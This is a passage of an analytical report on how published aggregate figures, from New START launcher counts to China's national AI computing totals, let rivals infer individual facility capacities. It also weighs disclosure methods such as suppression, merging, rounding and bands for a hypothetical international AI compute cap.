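The New START treaty limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia from February 2011 until it expired in February 2026. From 2018, it capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, among other limits. The two governments were to exchange detailed databases every March and September. According to the U.S. State Department (2023), only a small portion of this data was made public. The published data consisted of three totals per country, one of which counted deployed land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers together, here called launchers.

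The United States soon began publishing a breakdown of its own launchers by type. It didn't publish one for Russia because it had accepted a Russian demand to stop releasing Russian data (Kristensen 2012). Hans Kristensen tracked these figures for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that estimates nuclear arsenals. His readings show what an expert could infer from totals alone, and the US breakdown can be used to check his inferences about US forces.

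The total for February 2011 was 882 American launchers. Kristensen, in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* (2011), subtracted 450 land-based missiles and 288 submarine missiles and concluded that the other 144 were bombers. By September the total had fallen by 60 to 822, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011). Kristensen, in *New START Data* (2011), thought the total probably fell because nuclear equipment was removed from "phantom" bombers, which the treaty counted although they no longer had a nuclear mission.

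The September breakdown, released later, listed 448 land-based missiles, 249 submarine missiles and 125 bombers (Kristensen, 2011). If there had been 144 bombers in February, only 19 of the 60 missing launchers were bombers, and 39 were submarine missiles. If all 60 were bombers, there must have been 185 in February. The two inferences can't both be right. The weak point is probably the assumed 288 submarine missiles in February, which would fill 12 submarines. In September three submarines were empty and another was only partly loaded. The February release had no breakdown, so it can't show which inference is wrong.

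A year later, the breakdown showed the American changes, but the Russian changes were still known only as a net figure. The table combines the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012) and its next release with the September breakdown in Kristensen's *New Detailed Data For US Nuclear Forces Counted Under New START Treaty* (2012).

| | March 2012 | September 2012 | Change |
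| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US land-based missiles | 449 | 449 | 0 |
| US submarine missiles | 241 | 239 | −2 |
| US bombers | 122 | 118 | −4 |
| All US launchers | 812 | 806 | −6 |
| All Russian launchers | 494 | 491 | −3 |
| Russian warheads | 1,492 | 1,499 | +7 |

Even the breakdown could mislead. Kristensen found that 30 of the bombers listed as deployed at a base in North Dakota were retired aircraft stored in Arizona. They were listed in North Dakota because the treaty allowed bombers to count as deployed only at certain bases. He also attributed the drop in submarine missiles to ordinary maintenance rather than disarmament.

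Russia's figures led to a larger dispute. *New START Data Show Russian Increase, US Decrease Of Deployed Warheads* (Kristensen, 2014) reports that Russia's deployed warheads rose from 1,400 in September 2013 to 1,512 in March 2014. The total reached 1,796 by September 2016. Mac Thornberry, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, took the increase as evidence that the treaty was a "mistake and a failure", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Numbers Games*. *New START Data Shows Russian Warhead Increase Before Expected Decrease* (Kristensen, 2016) called the rise temporary. New submarines were entering service, and Kristensen expected Russia to retire older launchers before the 2018 deadline.

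Kristensen was right that the count would fall. It fell to 1,765 in March 2017 (Kristensen, *New START 2017*, 2017) and was 1,447 in September 2020 (U.S. State Department, *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 2020). Both men had the same totals, but Kristensen also used other information, such as the arrival of a new submarine on the Kamchatka peninsula a month earlier. The later fall is consistent with his explanation but doesn't show which weapons Russia removed.

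The series also shows how the frequency of releases affects what readers can see. The count rose by 131, from 1,512 in March 2014 to 1,643 in September (U.S. State Department, *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 2015), then fell by 61 to 1,582 in March 2015 (Kristensen, *New START Treaty Count*, 2015). If the totals had been released only each March, readers would have seen only a rise of 70.

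A state should be careful about being reassured by this record. Analysts struggled because each country had hundreds of launchers and some were always entering or leaving maintenance, so every half-yearly difference combined several changes. The example state has five facilities and only three changes in eight rounds, so its differences would be much easier to interpret.

### China's totals for AI computing

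China's government publishes national totals, in EFLOPS (10^18 operations per second), for "intelligent computing power", its term for AI computing capacity. The figures come from speeches and reports, not from declarations under an agreement.

In August 2025 the head of the National Data Administration gave the total as 780 EFLOPS (China Daily, 2025). The agency's annual report gave 1,590 for the end of that year, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The industry ministry's figure for the end of March 2026 was 1,882 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026).

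The total rose by 810 EFLOPS in about four months, then by 292 EFLOPS in three. If the figures count 16-bit operations, 810 EFLOPS is about 820 thousand H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an independent count based on chip sales, smuggling and domestic production, estimates that there are about 1.8 million H100e inside China and that Chinese companies rent another million abroad, with wide margins of error. On the 16-bit reading, China would have installed nearly half of its domestic stock in about four months, which seems unlikely.

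A change in coverage is a better guess. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025) reported that on 30 December 2025 the same agency put the computing resources its new national system could monitor at 857 EFLOPS. If the August figure of 780 EFLOPS had similar coverage, the real growth by December was 77 EFLOPS, and most of the jump to 1,590 EFLOPS came from counting more data centres. These announcements don't confirm this, and a different number format could also have contributed.

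Older targets and forecasts fit no better. A government plan translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set a 2025 target of 300 EFLOPS for all computing, with 35%, or 105 EFLOPS, for AI. The later official total is 15 times that AI target. The market research company IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025, according to the journalist Gu.

So a reader of China's series can't reliably tell how fast capacity grew, let alone which site expanded. A compute cap would remove much of this ambiguity, because the parties would have to agree on what the total includes before they could compare it with the cap. A fixed definition would make it easier both to judge compliance and to subtract one round's total from the next.

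Provincial totals can also be subtracted. Beijing added 38 EFLOPS of AI capacity in 2025, reaching a total of 60, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). If both figures have the same coverage, Beijing began the year with 22 EFLOPS, even if it never published that number. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) gives 65.5 EFLOPS for AI.

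Guizhou, a hub for data-centre construction in the southwest, had just over 150 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, more than 90% of it for AI (China Daily (2026)). By late July 2026 it had 176.57 EFLOPS, 98.4% of it for AI (GDN Online (2026)). If the earlier total is taken as 150, AI capacity grew by between 24 and 39 EFLOPS. The range is wide only because the earlier figures are approximate.

Subtracting these three provinces from the national 1,590 leaves roughly 1,300 for the rest of the country, if all the figures use the same definition. Jiangsu alone has 284 data centres, so the totals do not yet single out any one site. But each additional province that publishes its total shrinks the remainder, and if all but one published, anyone could work out the last one's total.

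## Combining totals with satellite, power and chip-sales estimates

A rival that subtracts one total from another still has to know which facilities changed, and satellite images will often show which ones. Analysts also use such images, along with permits, power supplies and chip sales, to estimate a site's capacity. Outside estimates, which are made without the declaration of the facility or state concerned, have a margin of error. A published total is exact, so a rival can use it to correct its estimates of individual sites.

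### Estimating a site from outside

The most detailed public account of the method is Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for a database of AI data centres that this research organisation maintains. Its analysts look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Then they count the cooling units, because almost all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat:

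IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is what the computers draw, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The capacity per unit comes from a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Its inputs, such as the number and diameter of the fans, are visible from above. For a Google building with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, the model gave 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling. The water flow in the building's permit corresponds to about 212 MW.

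Power then has to become a number of chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × server overhead)

This overhead covers everything else that draws power in and around the servers, such as ordinary processors and networking. Epoch AI sets it at 1.74 for servers not made by Nvidia. A hall with 100 MW of IT power would therefore hold about 57,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts each. Outsiders seldom know which chips a site has, so the analysts assume it holds whatever its owner was buying about three months earlier.

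Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, while Scher and colleagues define the H100e by speed on 16-bit numbers. The two measures give the same value for any chip that, like the H100, is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

When Epoch AI compared the cooling model with other evidence, such as a known number of chips, the predictions fell between 77% and 118% of the reference value. The analysts had tuned the model on those same references, so this range probably understates its error. More generally, they report that 80% of IT-power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. On a bell curve, 80% of cases lie within 1.28 standard deviations, so this corresponds to a standard error of about 26% (ln 1.4 / 1.28 = 0.26). For facility A, estimated at 900 thousand H100e, a factor of 1.4 gives a range of about 640 thousand to 1,260 thousand. The range for capacity is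 wider than this because the guess about chip types adds more error.

Air-quality permits also help in estimating a site's power because they list its backup generators and their capacity, although the largest sites increasingly have less backup than they would need to run at full load. Estimates from six sources for Stargate Abilene, a large OpenAI site in Texas, ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

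The worst errors come from misreading the equipment. The analysts first put a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible figure for its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't cover them.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* replies that images are still good enough to estimate capacity broadly and to follow construction. Its cases support the claim about construction better. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the estimates ranged from 200 to 500 MW, while the published figure was 300 MW. The developer of a site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced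 in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed that the foundations weren't finished.

Images can also show when a building starts operating. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which covers a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, dates the start of operation partly from the coloured streaks that spinning fans leave in a satellite photograph. Images are therefore fairly good at showing where and when a state expanded, but much worse at showing by how much. Published totals are better for measuring the size of an expansion than for locating or dating it.

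### How much of the world's compute outsiders have located

Chip sales provide a separate way to estimate compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI's data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but puts the share in identified facilities at only 15%. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity in early November 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%.

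These figures measure different things. Sales and company accounts show who bought chips, but a buyer with twenty data centres can install them in any of the twenty. Outsiders can therefore know who owns 78% of the chips and be able to locate far fewer. The 15% also comes from an older edition of the database, which had just over a dozen sites when it opened in November 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 86 sites and 44% coverage for mid-September 2026, and Epoch AI had 96 sites by late November. The 15% is also a share of chips, while the 45% is a share of computing capacity, which gives the newest chips more weight.

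Most of the sites are in the United States, so coverage of other countries may be much lower. A government with its own satellites and informants presumably does better than a public database, but outsiders can't say by how much. The example below assumes that the rival has found all five facilities and estimates each with a 26% error.

### What an exact total adds

Before round 1, the rival's standard error is 234 on A (26% of 900) and 65 on B. As in the (p,q) rule, it can also estimate A by subtracting its estimates of the other four facilities from the total. The error of that result comes entirely from the other four. If their errors are independent, they add up in squares:

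√(65² + 31² + 21² + 13²) = 76

The subtraction therefore estimates A far better than the satellite images do. Averaging both estimates, each weighted by the inverse of its squared error, brings the error down slightly further, to 72. For any facility i with standard error sᵢ, the same steps give

variance of i, given the total = sᵢ² × (1 − sᵢ² / Σsⱼ²)

where the sum runs over all facilities, including i, and the standard error is the square root of the variance. The formula assumes normally distributed, independent errors.

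| Facility | True capacity | Error before the total | Error after the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 900 | 234 | 72 |
| B | 250 | 65 | 63 |
| C | 120 | 31 | 31 |
| D | 80 | 21 | 21 |
| E | 50 | 13 | 13 |

Adding the total reduces the error on A from 26% of its capacity to 8%, but barely changes the error on B. If the state wants a protected range of 90 on each side of A's capacity, the chance that the rival's best estimate falls inside it rises from 30% to 79%. This is the same dominance effect as before, but it is stronger in squared errors, since A has 64% of the capacity and 90% of the variance. With five equal facilities of 280 each, the total would reduce the error on each only from 73 to 65.

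Suppose the rival estimates 1,050 for A, 240 for B, 130 for C, 75 for D and 55 for E. These sum to 1,550, which is 150 too high. The rival attributes about 90% of the excess to A and 7% to B, in proportion to their variances. Its estimate of A drops to 914, close to the true 900, but its estimate of B drops to about 230, further from the true 250.

Once the total is public, disguising A's cooling equipment would do almost nothing to protect A. Doubling the rival's initial error on A raises its final error on A only from 72 to 75, whereas doubling its initial error on B raises the final error to 118. A rival that can estimate B, C, D and E to within 10% can estimate A to within 29, or about 3%, however well the state hides A.

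Assuming independent errors probably understates how much the published total reveals about the smaller facilities. Epoch AI applies the same cooling model to many sites, so if the model overestimates capacity at one site, it may do so at all of them. In the extreme case where every estimate is exactly 20% too high, the estimates sum to 1,680. If the rival knows that its errors are shared in this way, it can divide each estimate by 1.2 and get all five capacities exactly.

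In an intermediate case, the 26% might consist of a shared error of 20% and a separate error of about 17% at each site. The total then cuts the error on A to 59 and the error on B to 43. So a state can't assume its smaller sites are safe just because the simple formula gives almost no change for them.

### Inferring chip types from power

A total declared in H100e does not list chip types, but newer chips do more computation per watt. A rival can therefore divide declared capacity by estimated power to get a rough idea of which chip generation the state is using. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, its page on Horinger and its current list of the largest sites.

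| Site | Capacity (H100e) | IT power (MW) | H100e per MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 | 480 |
| Google Omaha, whole site | 199,000 | 237 | 840 |
| Omaha, first building | 40,000 | 79 | 510 |
| Omaha, second building | 48,000 | 79 | 610 |
| Omaha, third building | 111,000 | 79 | 1,410 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,112,000 | 946 | 1,180 |

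These ratios aren't evidence of what the sites contain. Epoch AI calculated the Omaha capacities from the power and an assumption about which Google chips each building has, so the Omaha ratios just reflect that assumption. The table is still useful for showing what ratio to expect from each kind of chip. Under a compute cap, the state would declare the capacity itself, so the ratio would contain new information.

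Suppose images suggest that D's new hall in round 2 has 50 MW of IT power. D's total rose by 60 thousand H100e, which gives 1,200 H100e per MW. If the power estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the ratio lies between about 860 and 1,680. That range would rule out chips as inefficient as those at Horinger, but would not distinguish Colossus 2's mixture from that of the third building at Omaha. Outsiders can therefore tell chip generations apart when their H100e per MW differs by a factor of two or more, but will struggle with neighbouring generations.

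Omaha also shows why data on a new building is more informative than data on a whole site, since the site's average of 840 matches none of its three buildings. A national total mixes chip generations in the same way, but the difference between two rounds isolates the latest purchases, which are the best evidence of whether export controls still work.

The calculation that cut the error on A to 8% assumed that the rival knew the chip types. If it doesn't, a total below its expectations could mean either that A has less power than it appeared to or that its chips are older, and the total alone can't show which. More rounds help, because each new hall adds a separate ratio. A rise in the total with no new construction anywhere would suggest that the state had replaced old chips with better ones.

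### Sites that a rival hasn't found

So far the rival has known about every facility. Suppose now that it has never found facility E, which the state includes in its total. The rival can subtract what it does know:

residual = total − sum of the outside estimates for known facilities

In round 1 the residual should be about 50, which is E's capacity. But the estimates for A, B, C and D have a combined error of 246, so the rival could easily get −150 or 250 instead. The residual would have to exceed about 400 for the probability of getting it by chance to fall below one in twenty. The rival therefore can't reliably detect a secret site of any ordinary size from a single total.

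The position changes when the state builds a secret site between two rounds. Suppose that the 60 added in round 2 had gone to a new, hidden site instead of to D. Nothing changes at the five known facilities, so whatever the rival gets wrong about A in round 1, it gets wrong by the same amount in round 2. When it subtracts one residual from the other, these errors cancel:

change in residual = growth at hidden sites + error in the estimated growth at known sites

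If known sites don't grow, the last term is zero and the residual is exactly the hidden 60. Had the same site been running since before round 1, its 60 would have been too small to distinguish from an error of 246. Even some visible construction does little to hide a new site. If D openly added 60 and a secret site added 40, the total would rise by 100. The rival would estimate D's open growth with an error of about 16, leaving a residual of 40 ± 16, two and a half times its standard error. A state with a site to hide therefore has a strong reason to finish it before declarations begin.

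Residuals can also lead the rival to suspect sites that don't exist. If A expanded in round 3 by replacing chips inside an existing hall, satellite images wouldn't show the change, and the rival might attribute the rise of 20 in the total to a secret site.

Timing causes similar mistakes. Epoch AI allows three months for installing the servers in a completed building at Horinger. A round in the draft by Scher and colleagues lasts about as long. A rival that dated D's new hall one round late would see what looked like a hidden site of 60 appear in round 2 and mostly vanish in round 3. The rival could guard against this by waiting to see whether a residual lasts.

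A lasting residual gives the size of a hidden site, which narrows the search, but not its location. At the power-to-compute ratios of Horinger and Colossus 2, 60,000 H100e would need between 50 and 125 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100e, if nobody has tried to hide them. They base this mainly on a single study, in which an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed four below it.

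They are less confident about deliberate concealment and say that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out. D and E both fall in that range. For the largest possible hidden cluster, they offer only a rough limit based on chip sales. After more tracing, something like a million chips worldwide might still have no known owner. That limit is far too loose to check compliance with the example state's cap, since a million H100s would be two thirds of the cap.

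### The Soviet machine-building residual

Western analysts used residuals for decades to study Soviet military output. The Soviet government published a defence budget that left out most weapons purchases, but its industrial statistics had to include the factories that made the weapons. Freeman's *A New Source for Figures on Soviet Military Output*, which the CIA released in 1994, explains how the agency's analysts calculated military output by subtracting civilian machinery from total machinery output.

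Soviet handbooks avoided absolute values and gave percentages, so the analysts had to piece the starting figures together from passing remarks. For instance, a budget speech stated that cutting industrial costs by 1% would save 1.370 billion new roubles, which puts total costs at 137 billion. A textbook on machine-building technology supplied the 1958 output of the whole machinery sector. From there the calculation ran as follows, in billions of old roubles at 1955 prices:

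| | 1955 | 1958 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine building and metal working | 174 | 255 |
| Machine building alone | 140 | 207 |
| Without double counting and unfinished work | 112 | 163 |
| Without repair work | 106 | 153 |
| Without consumer goods, adjusted for trade | 100 | 144 |
| Civilian investment in equipment | 50 | 82 |
| Left for military and other secret equipment | 50 | 62 |

Freeman compared the result with two economists' figures from Soviet national-income data, which after adjustment came to 46 billion for 1955 and 58 billion for 1958. The close agreement is encouraging, but the military residual is sensitive to small errors. If the 144 billion in the 1958 column were 5% too high, the residual would be 12% too high.

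A change of definition also nearly spoiled the calculation. After 1955 the machinery sector apparently stopped counting repairs done outside specialised repair enterprises. Freeman inferred this from tables on repair labour, because the published figures were otherwise inconsistent. The missing repairs were worth 12.5 billion in 1955, about as much as the military residual grew over the next three years. Persistent errors cancel between rounds only if the total is defined the same way each time.

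Later attempts ended in a long dispute. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison, 2003) compares estimates of Soviet military spending in 1980. William Lee, a former CIA employee who based his estimates on the machinery residual, estimated 93 to 106 billion roubles. The CIA counted weapons and priced them, and got 94 billion. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute applied a different method to published data and got 48.7 billion. The Soviet budget of the time listed 17.1 billion, and figures released after 1989 raised this to 48.9 billion.

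Harrison notes doubts that the later figures were complete, so this apparent defeat for the residual method isn't conclusive. He also presents a Soviet document with much higher numbers than anyone had proposed, but he can't fully confirm that it is authentic. There is therefore still no agreed figure to check Lee's estimates against. Harrison also warns that relying on a small residual between two large numbers is "always hazardous", because a small percentage error in either number becomes a large one in the difference.

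A rival reading compute declarations would start from a better position than Freeman's colleagues, who had to reconstruct both the total and the civilian uses. Under a cap, the state would publish the total, using an agreed definition, and only the estimates for known sites would be uncertain.

### Leak or verification

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden capacity decides whether verification succeeds, because otherwise an agreement covers only the compute that states choose to show. On this view, a published total that helps outsiders find more sites is an advantage. The Federation of American Scientists sees satellite images as one layer of verification for future AI agreements. It cites the Colossus site, where aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when xAI had permits for 15.

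Soviet officials, by contrast, objected to such arithmetic. Harrison mentions a 1937 archive document showing that they understood how a published residual for heavy industry could expose military purchases. A state that fully complies with a compute cap could make the same objection, because agreeing to stay below 1,500 doesn't commit it to disclosing where it builds.

The objection is stronger than it first appears, because an unexplained surplus in the total reveals only sites that the state has declared. A cheating state would leave its secret site out of the total, so there would be no surplus to find. Outsiders can catch the omission only if they can see the site, and even then comparing levels is a weak test. If the state left a visible site of 200 out of its round 1 total, the outside estimates would exceed the declaration by about 200, which is smaller than the error of around 250.

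Comparing growth in the declared total with growth in the outside estimates works better than comparing their levels. If a large new hall starts running and the declared total doesn't rise, the state has to explain why. It might answer that the hall is still empty or that it closed older capacity elsewhere, and an inspector could check either claim. Understating the total over many rounds is harder than doing it once, because the government's declarations and explanations have to stay consistent with all visible construction.

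Comparing published totals with outside estimates helps verification when construction is visible but the total doesn't reflect it. It harms states that report honestly when they declare growth a rival can't see, because the rival can infer that there are sites it hasn't found. If international inspectors already hold the full register in confidence, they don't need the comparison to find declared sites, and it only leaks information to rivals. If no outsider has the register, other governments will want totals precise enough for this kind of check, and the state will have to accept that its new sites become easier to find.

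## Publishing less: merging, rounding, bands and delay

A state that worries about these inferences can publish less. Hundepool and colleagues distinguish methods that deliberately add errors to the data from methods that only remove detail. Removing detail is the obvious first step, because everything the state publishes stays true.

### Withholding some of the figures

A state under a cap can't withhold its national total, but it can withhold figures in a breakdown if they fail the disclosure tests. Suppose the example state also reports by province in round 1, with 900 thousand H100e for A's province, 370 thousand for the province with B and C, and 130 thousand for the one with D and E. If it withholds only the first figure, anyone can recover it by subtracting the other two from the national total of 1,400 thousand.

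The state therefore has to withhold another figure that would have been safe on its own, which statisticians call complementary suppression. If the state withholds the 130, a rival knows that the two missing figures add up to 1,030, so the rival's upper limit for A is only 14% too high. Withholding the 370 instead raises the limit to 1,270, which is 41% too high, but leaves only the smallest province's figure public.

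Tables with both rows and columns cost more. Suppose that the state breaks its capacity down by age of chip as well:

| | Older chips | Newer chips | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facility A | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| Facilities B to E | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| **Total** | **800** | **600** | **1,400** |

If the state wants to publish the totals but hide A's 400 in newer chips, it has to withhold all four inner figures. If it withholds only the 400, a rival can subtract A's 500 in older chips from A's total of 900. If it also withholds the 500, the rival can subtract the other 200 in newer chips from the newer-chip total of 600. Even with all four figures withheld, the totals show that A has between 100 and 600 in newer chips. It can't have more than the newer-chip total of 600, and older chips can account for at most 800 of its 900.

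The US Bureau of Labor Statistics protects its Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which covers more than 10 million business sites, by withholding statistics. According to Webb, Protivash and colleagues (2025), in *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW*, the Bureau withholds about 60% of roughly 3.6 million statistics. They point out that withholding this much protects only against a weak attacker, one who can do linear algebra but has no outside data. A rival with satellite images does have outside data, and is therefore a stronger attacker.

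The protection can also fail when several bodies publish from the same data. Each US state owns its part of the census and may release its own figures. Webb and colleagues warn that one state's release, combined with the Bureau's, could expose figures that the Bureau withheld for another state.

A series of rounds creates the same problem for a single publisher. Suppose the example state withholds the figures for A's province and the province of B and C in round 1, but withholds those for A's province and the province of D and E in round 2. The state then publishes the 370 for B and C in round 2. A rival who knows that B and C haven't changed can fill in the 370 for round 1 and work out A's 900. The state therefore has to withhold the same figures in every round, even when some of them would pass the tests.

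### Merging states or classes of facility

If the example state and its ally publish only a joint total, that total will be 2,000 in round 1, 2,060 in round 2 and 2,080 in round 3. A rival that knows the ally has built nothing can calculate the example state's changes of 60 and 20 as easily as before. Merging hides the size of a state's capacity much better than its growth, unless the other members are building too.

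A joint total also can't show that each member respects its own cap. If the ally's cap is 700, the two caps add up to 2,200. A joint total of 2,080 is under their sum, even though the example state could have 1,550, which is over its cap of 1,500, and the ally 530. Merging therefore makes sense only for states that share one cap, and they would have to trust each other with the figures.

Within one state, merging means publishing fewer classes of facility. Suppose E is the only government facility, and the state reports government and commercial capacity separately in round 1, then switches to publishing only the national total. The government figure of 50 from round 1 still gives E's exact capacity in round 2 and is only 10 too high from round 3 on. A state that intends to merge classes should do so from the first round.

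### The European Union's data-centre scheme

To promote energy efficiency, the European Union already collects detailed figures on data centres and publishes merged ones. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report each site's owner, location, power, energy and water use, among other things, every year. The Commission and the member state concerned must keep the figures for individual sites confidential, because disclosure could harm the operators' commercial interests.

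The public can see the number of reporting data centres in each member state and in the whole Union, how many fall into each size class, their total power, energy and water use, and their average efficiency figures. The Commission breaks these averages down by type or size only if the category contains at least three data centres. The regulation sets no such minimum for the national totals, even if only one data centre reports. It also sets no dominance test.

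Size classes can reveal a large site's approximate capacity even when the country also has several smaller sites. Suppose a country has four reporting data centres with a total capacity of 60 megawatts (MW). Three are in the class from 1 to 2 MW and one is in the top class, above 10 MW. The three smaller ones have between 3 and 6 MW together, so the large one has between 54 and 57 MW. This attack would not work on the example state, because all five of its facilities would be in the top class.

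The scheme has struggled to get complete data. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that only a minority of data centres reported in the first round, and some member states sent nothing. The Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that confidentiality concerns then compromised the second round. These concerns stem partly from a conflict in the law. The directive behind the scheme asks operators to publish data on each site, while the regulation makes the same data confidential. An industry guide from EUDCA, the European data centre association, concludes that each member state will have to choose between them. If some states publish their sites and others don't, outsiders can subtract the published sites from the Union's totals.

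The Union has since moved towards publishing more about each site. In September 2026 the Commission released a further regulation, subject to two months' scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council, that provides for yearly labels for individual data centres from August 2027. The labels will be public, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026). National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026) explains that they would show selected indicators with grades from A to G, while other site data would stay confidential.

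One of these indicators is power usage effectiveness, a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Outsiders who estimate a site's capacity from its power supply otherwise have to guess this ratio. In the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft from March, grade C covers values above 1.25 and up to 1.35. If a site with this grade draws 100 MW on average, its computers use between 74 and 80 MW. A state that keeps capacities secret should check what its other regulators publish about the same sites.

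### Rounding, and the plutonium declarations

If a state rounds its total to the nearest multiple of b, readers know the true total to within b/2. The closest thing to a treaty precedent is a set of guidelines on civil plutonium that nine governments, including the United States, Russia and China, adopted as national policy in 1997. The International Atomic Energy Agency circulated the text as INFCIRC/549, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998).

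Each government commits to publishing its holdings of unirradiated plutonium as of 31 December every year, rounded to 100 kg. It reports quantities under 50 kg only as "less than 50 kg". The form has four lines, for plutonium at reprocessing plants, at fuel fabrication plants, in finished fuel at reactors and elsewhere, with the previous year's figures in brackets. Governments only estimate the plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and they round it to 1,000 kg. China's note commits it to publishing the figures for unirradiated plutonium but not those for spent fuel.

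The rounding hides little about a large stock. Adding up the four lines gives the national holding to within 200 kg, and if a country has only one reprocessing plant, the first line gives that plant's stock to within 50 kg. Changes in a stock are harder to read. Growth from 2,040 to 2,060 kg appears as an increase of 100 kg, while growth from 2,060 to 2,140 kg doesn't appear at all.

The plutonium guidelines show that rival powers will accept regular rounded declarations on a standard form. They set no limit on holdings, so they don't show that rounded figures can be used to enforce one. The stated purpose of publishing the figures is transparency and public understanding. The guidelines leave verification to international safeguards, and they require each government to keep records precise enough to calculate its stock at any time. Participation is voluntary, and the Institute for Science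 and International Security, a research group on nuclear weapons, listed the Netherlands, Sweden, Italy, India and Spain as holders of separated plutonium that had not joined.

Rounding the example state's totals to the nearest 100 would give 1,400 in round 1 and 1,500 from round 2 on. But a rounded 1,500 could stand for any total from 1,450 to 1,550, so nobody could tell whether the state was within its cap.

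### Bands

A band avoids this problem if one of its limits is the cap. The state announces only the limits between which its total lies. Suppose the bands are 100 wide and each includes its upper limit, because a total of exactly 1,500 complies. The state then announces "1,300 to 1,400" in round 1, when its total is 1,400, and "1,400 to 1,500" in each of rounds 2 to 8.

Publishing bands hides a good deal from a rival who has no other information. Exact totals revealed D's addition of 60, whereas the bands for rounds 1 and 2 are consistent with any growth up to almost 200. The changes at A and E in round 3 do not show up in the bands.

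Bands protect much less against a rival who already knows how much each facility has grown. If adding 60 takes the total across a boundary, the total must be within 60 of that boundary both before and after. Here the boundary is 1,400, so the total in round 2 is between 1,400 and 1,460.

A known addition that causes no crossing also helps. A rival that began watching in round 2 would know only that the total was between 1,400 and 1,500. When the total rises by 20 in round 3 and stays in the band, the rival learns that it was at most 1,480 before and is above 1,420 now. For bands of width w and a known addition g smaller than w, the range shrinks from w to

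g if the total crosses a boundary, and w − g if it doesn't

Reductions work in the same way. The table follows a rival that has watched from the start and knows every change:

| Round | Known change | Published band | What the rival can infer | True total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | | 1,300 to 1,400 | 1,300 to 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 2 | +60 | 1,400 to 1,500 | 1,400 to 1,460 | 1,460 |
| 3 to 8 | +20 | 1,400 to 1,500 | 1,420 to 1,480 | 1,480 |
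| 9, if E closes | −40 | 1,400 to 1,500 | 1,400 to 1,440 | 1,440 |

By round 9, the range has shrunk from 100 to 40, although the published band has been the same for eight rounds. In general, a rival can shift each round's band back by the growth since round 1 and keep only the values that all the shifted bands have in common. If the boundaries end up in random places relative to the true total, the nearest one on either side is on average w/(n + 1) away after n rounds, so

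average remaining range = 2w/(n + 1)

With bands of 100, that is 50 after three rounds and 22 after eight. A state that changes as rarely as the example state loses its protection more slowly.

Few rivals know the changes exactly. With the 26% error assumed for outside estimates, D's addition could be from about 29 to 91, and the crossing in round 2 would then show only that the total was between 1,400 and 1,491. A rival relying on satellites alone would therefore learn almost nothing beyond the published band. D's operator, however, knows that the addition was exactly 60.

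The state also has to keep the band boundaries fixed. Suppose it published "1,400 to 1,500" in one round, then redrew the bands and published "1,450 to 1,550" in the next. If capacity had not changed, readers could combine the two and place the total between 1,450 and 1,500.

Bands hide the growth of small facilities fairly well, but they do little to hide A. The exact round 1 total cut a rival's standard error on A from 234 to 72. A band 100 wide adds an error of about 29 to the total (100/√12, if every value in the band is equally likely), which raises the rival's error on A only to 77. To keep that error at 150, the state would need a band about 620 wide, from which others would learn very little about a state whose cap is 1,500.

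Bands also make verification harder. With bands of 100, a hall of 60 often wouldn't change the declaration, so the state could leave the hall out without contradicting what satellites show.

### Publishing late

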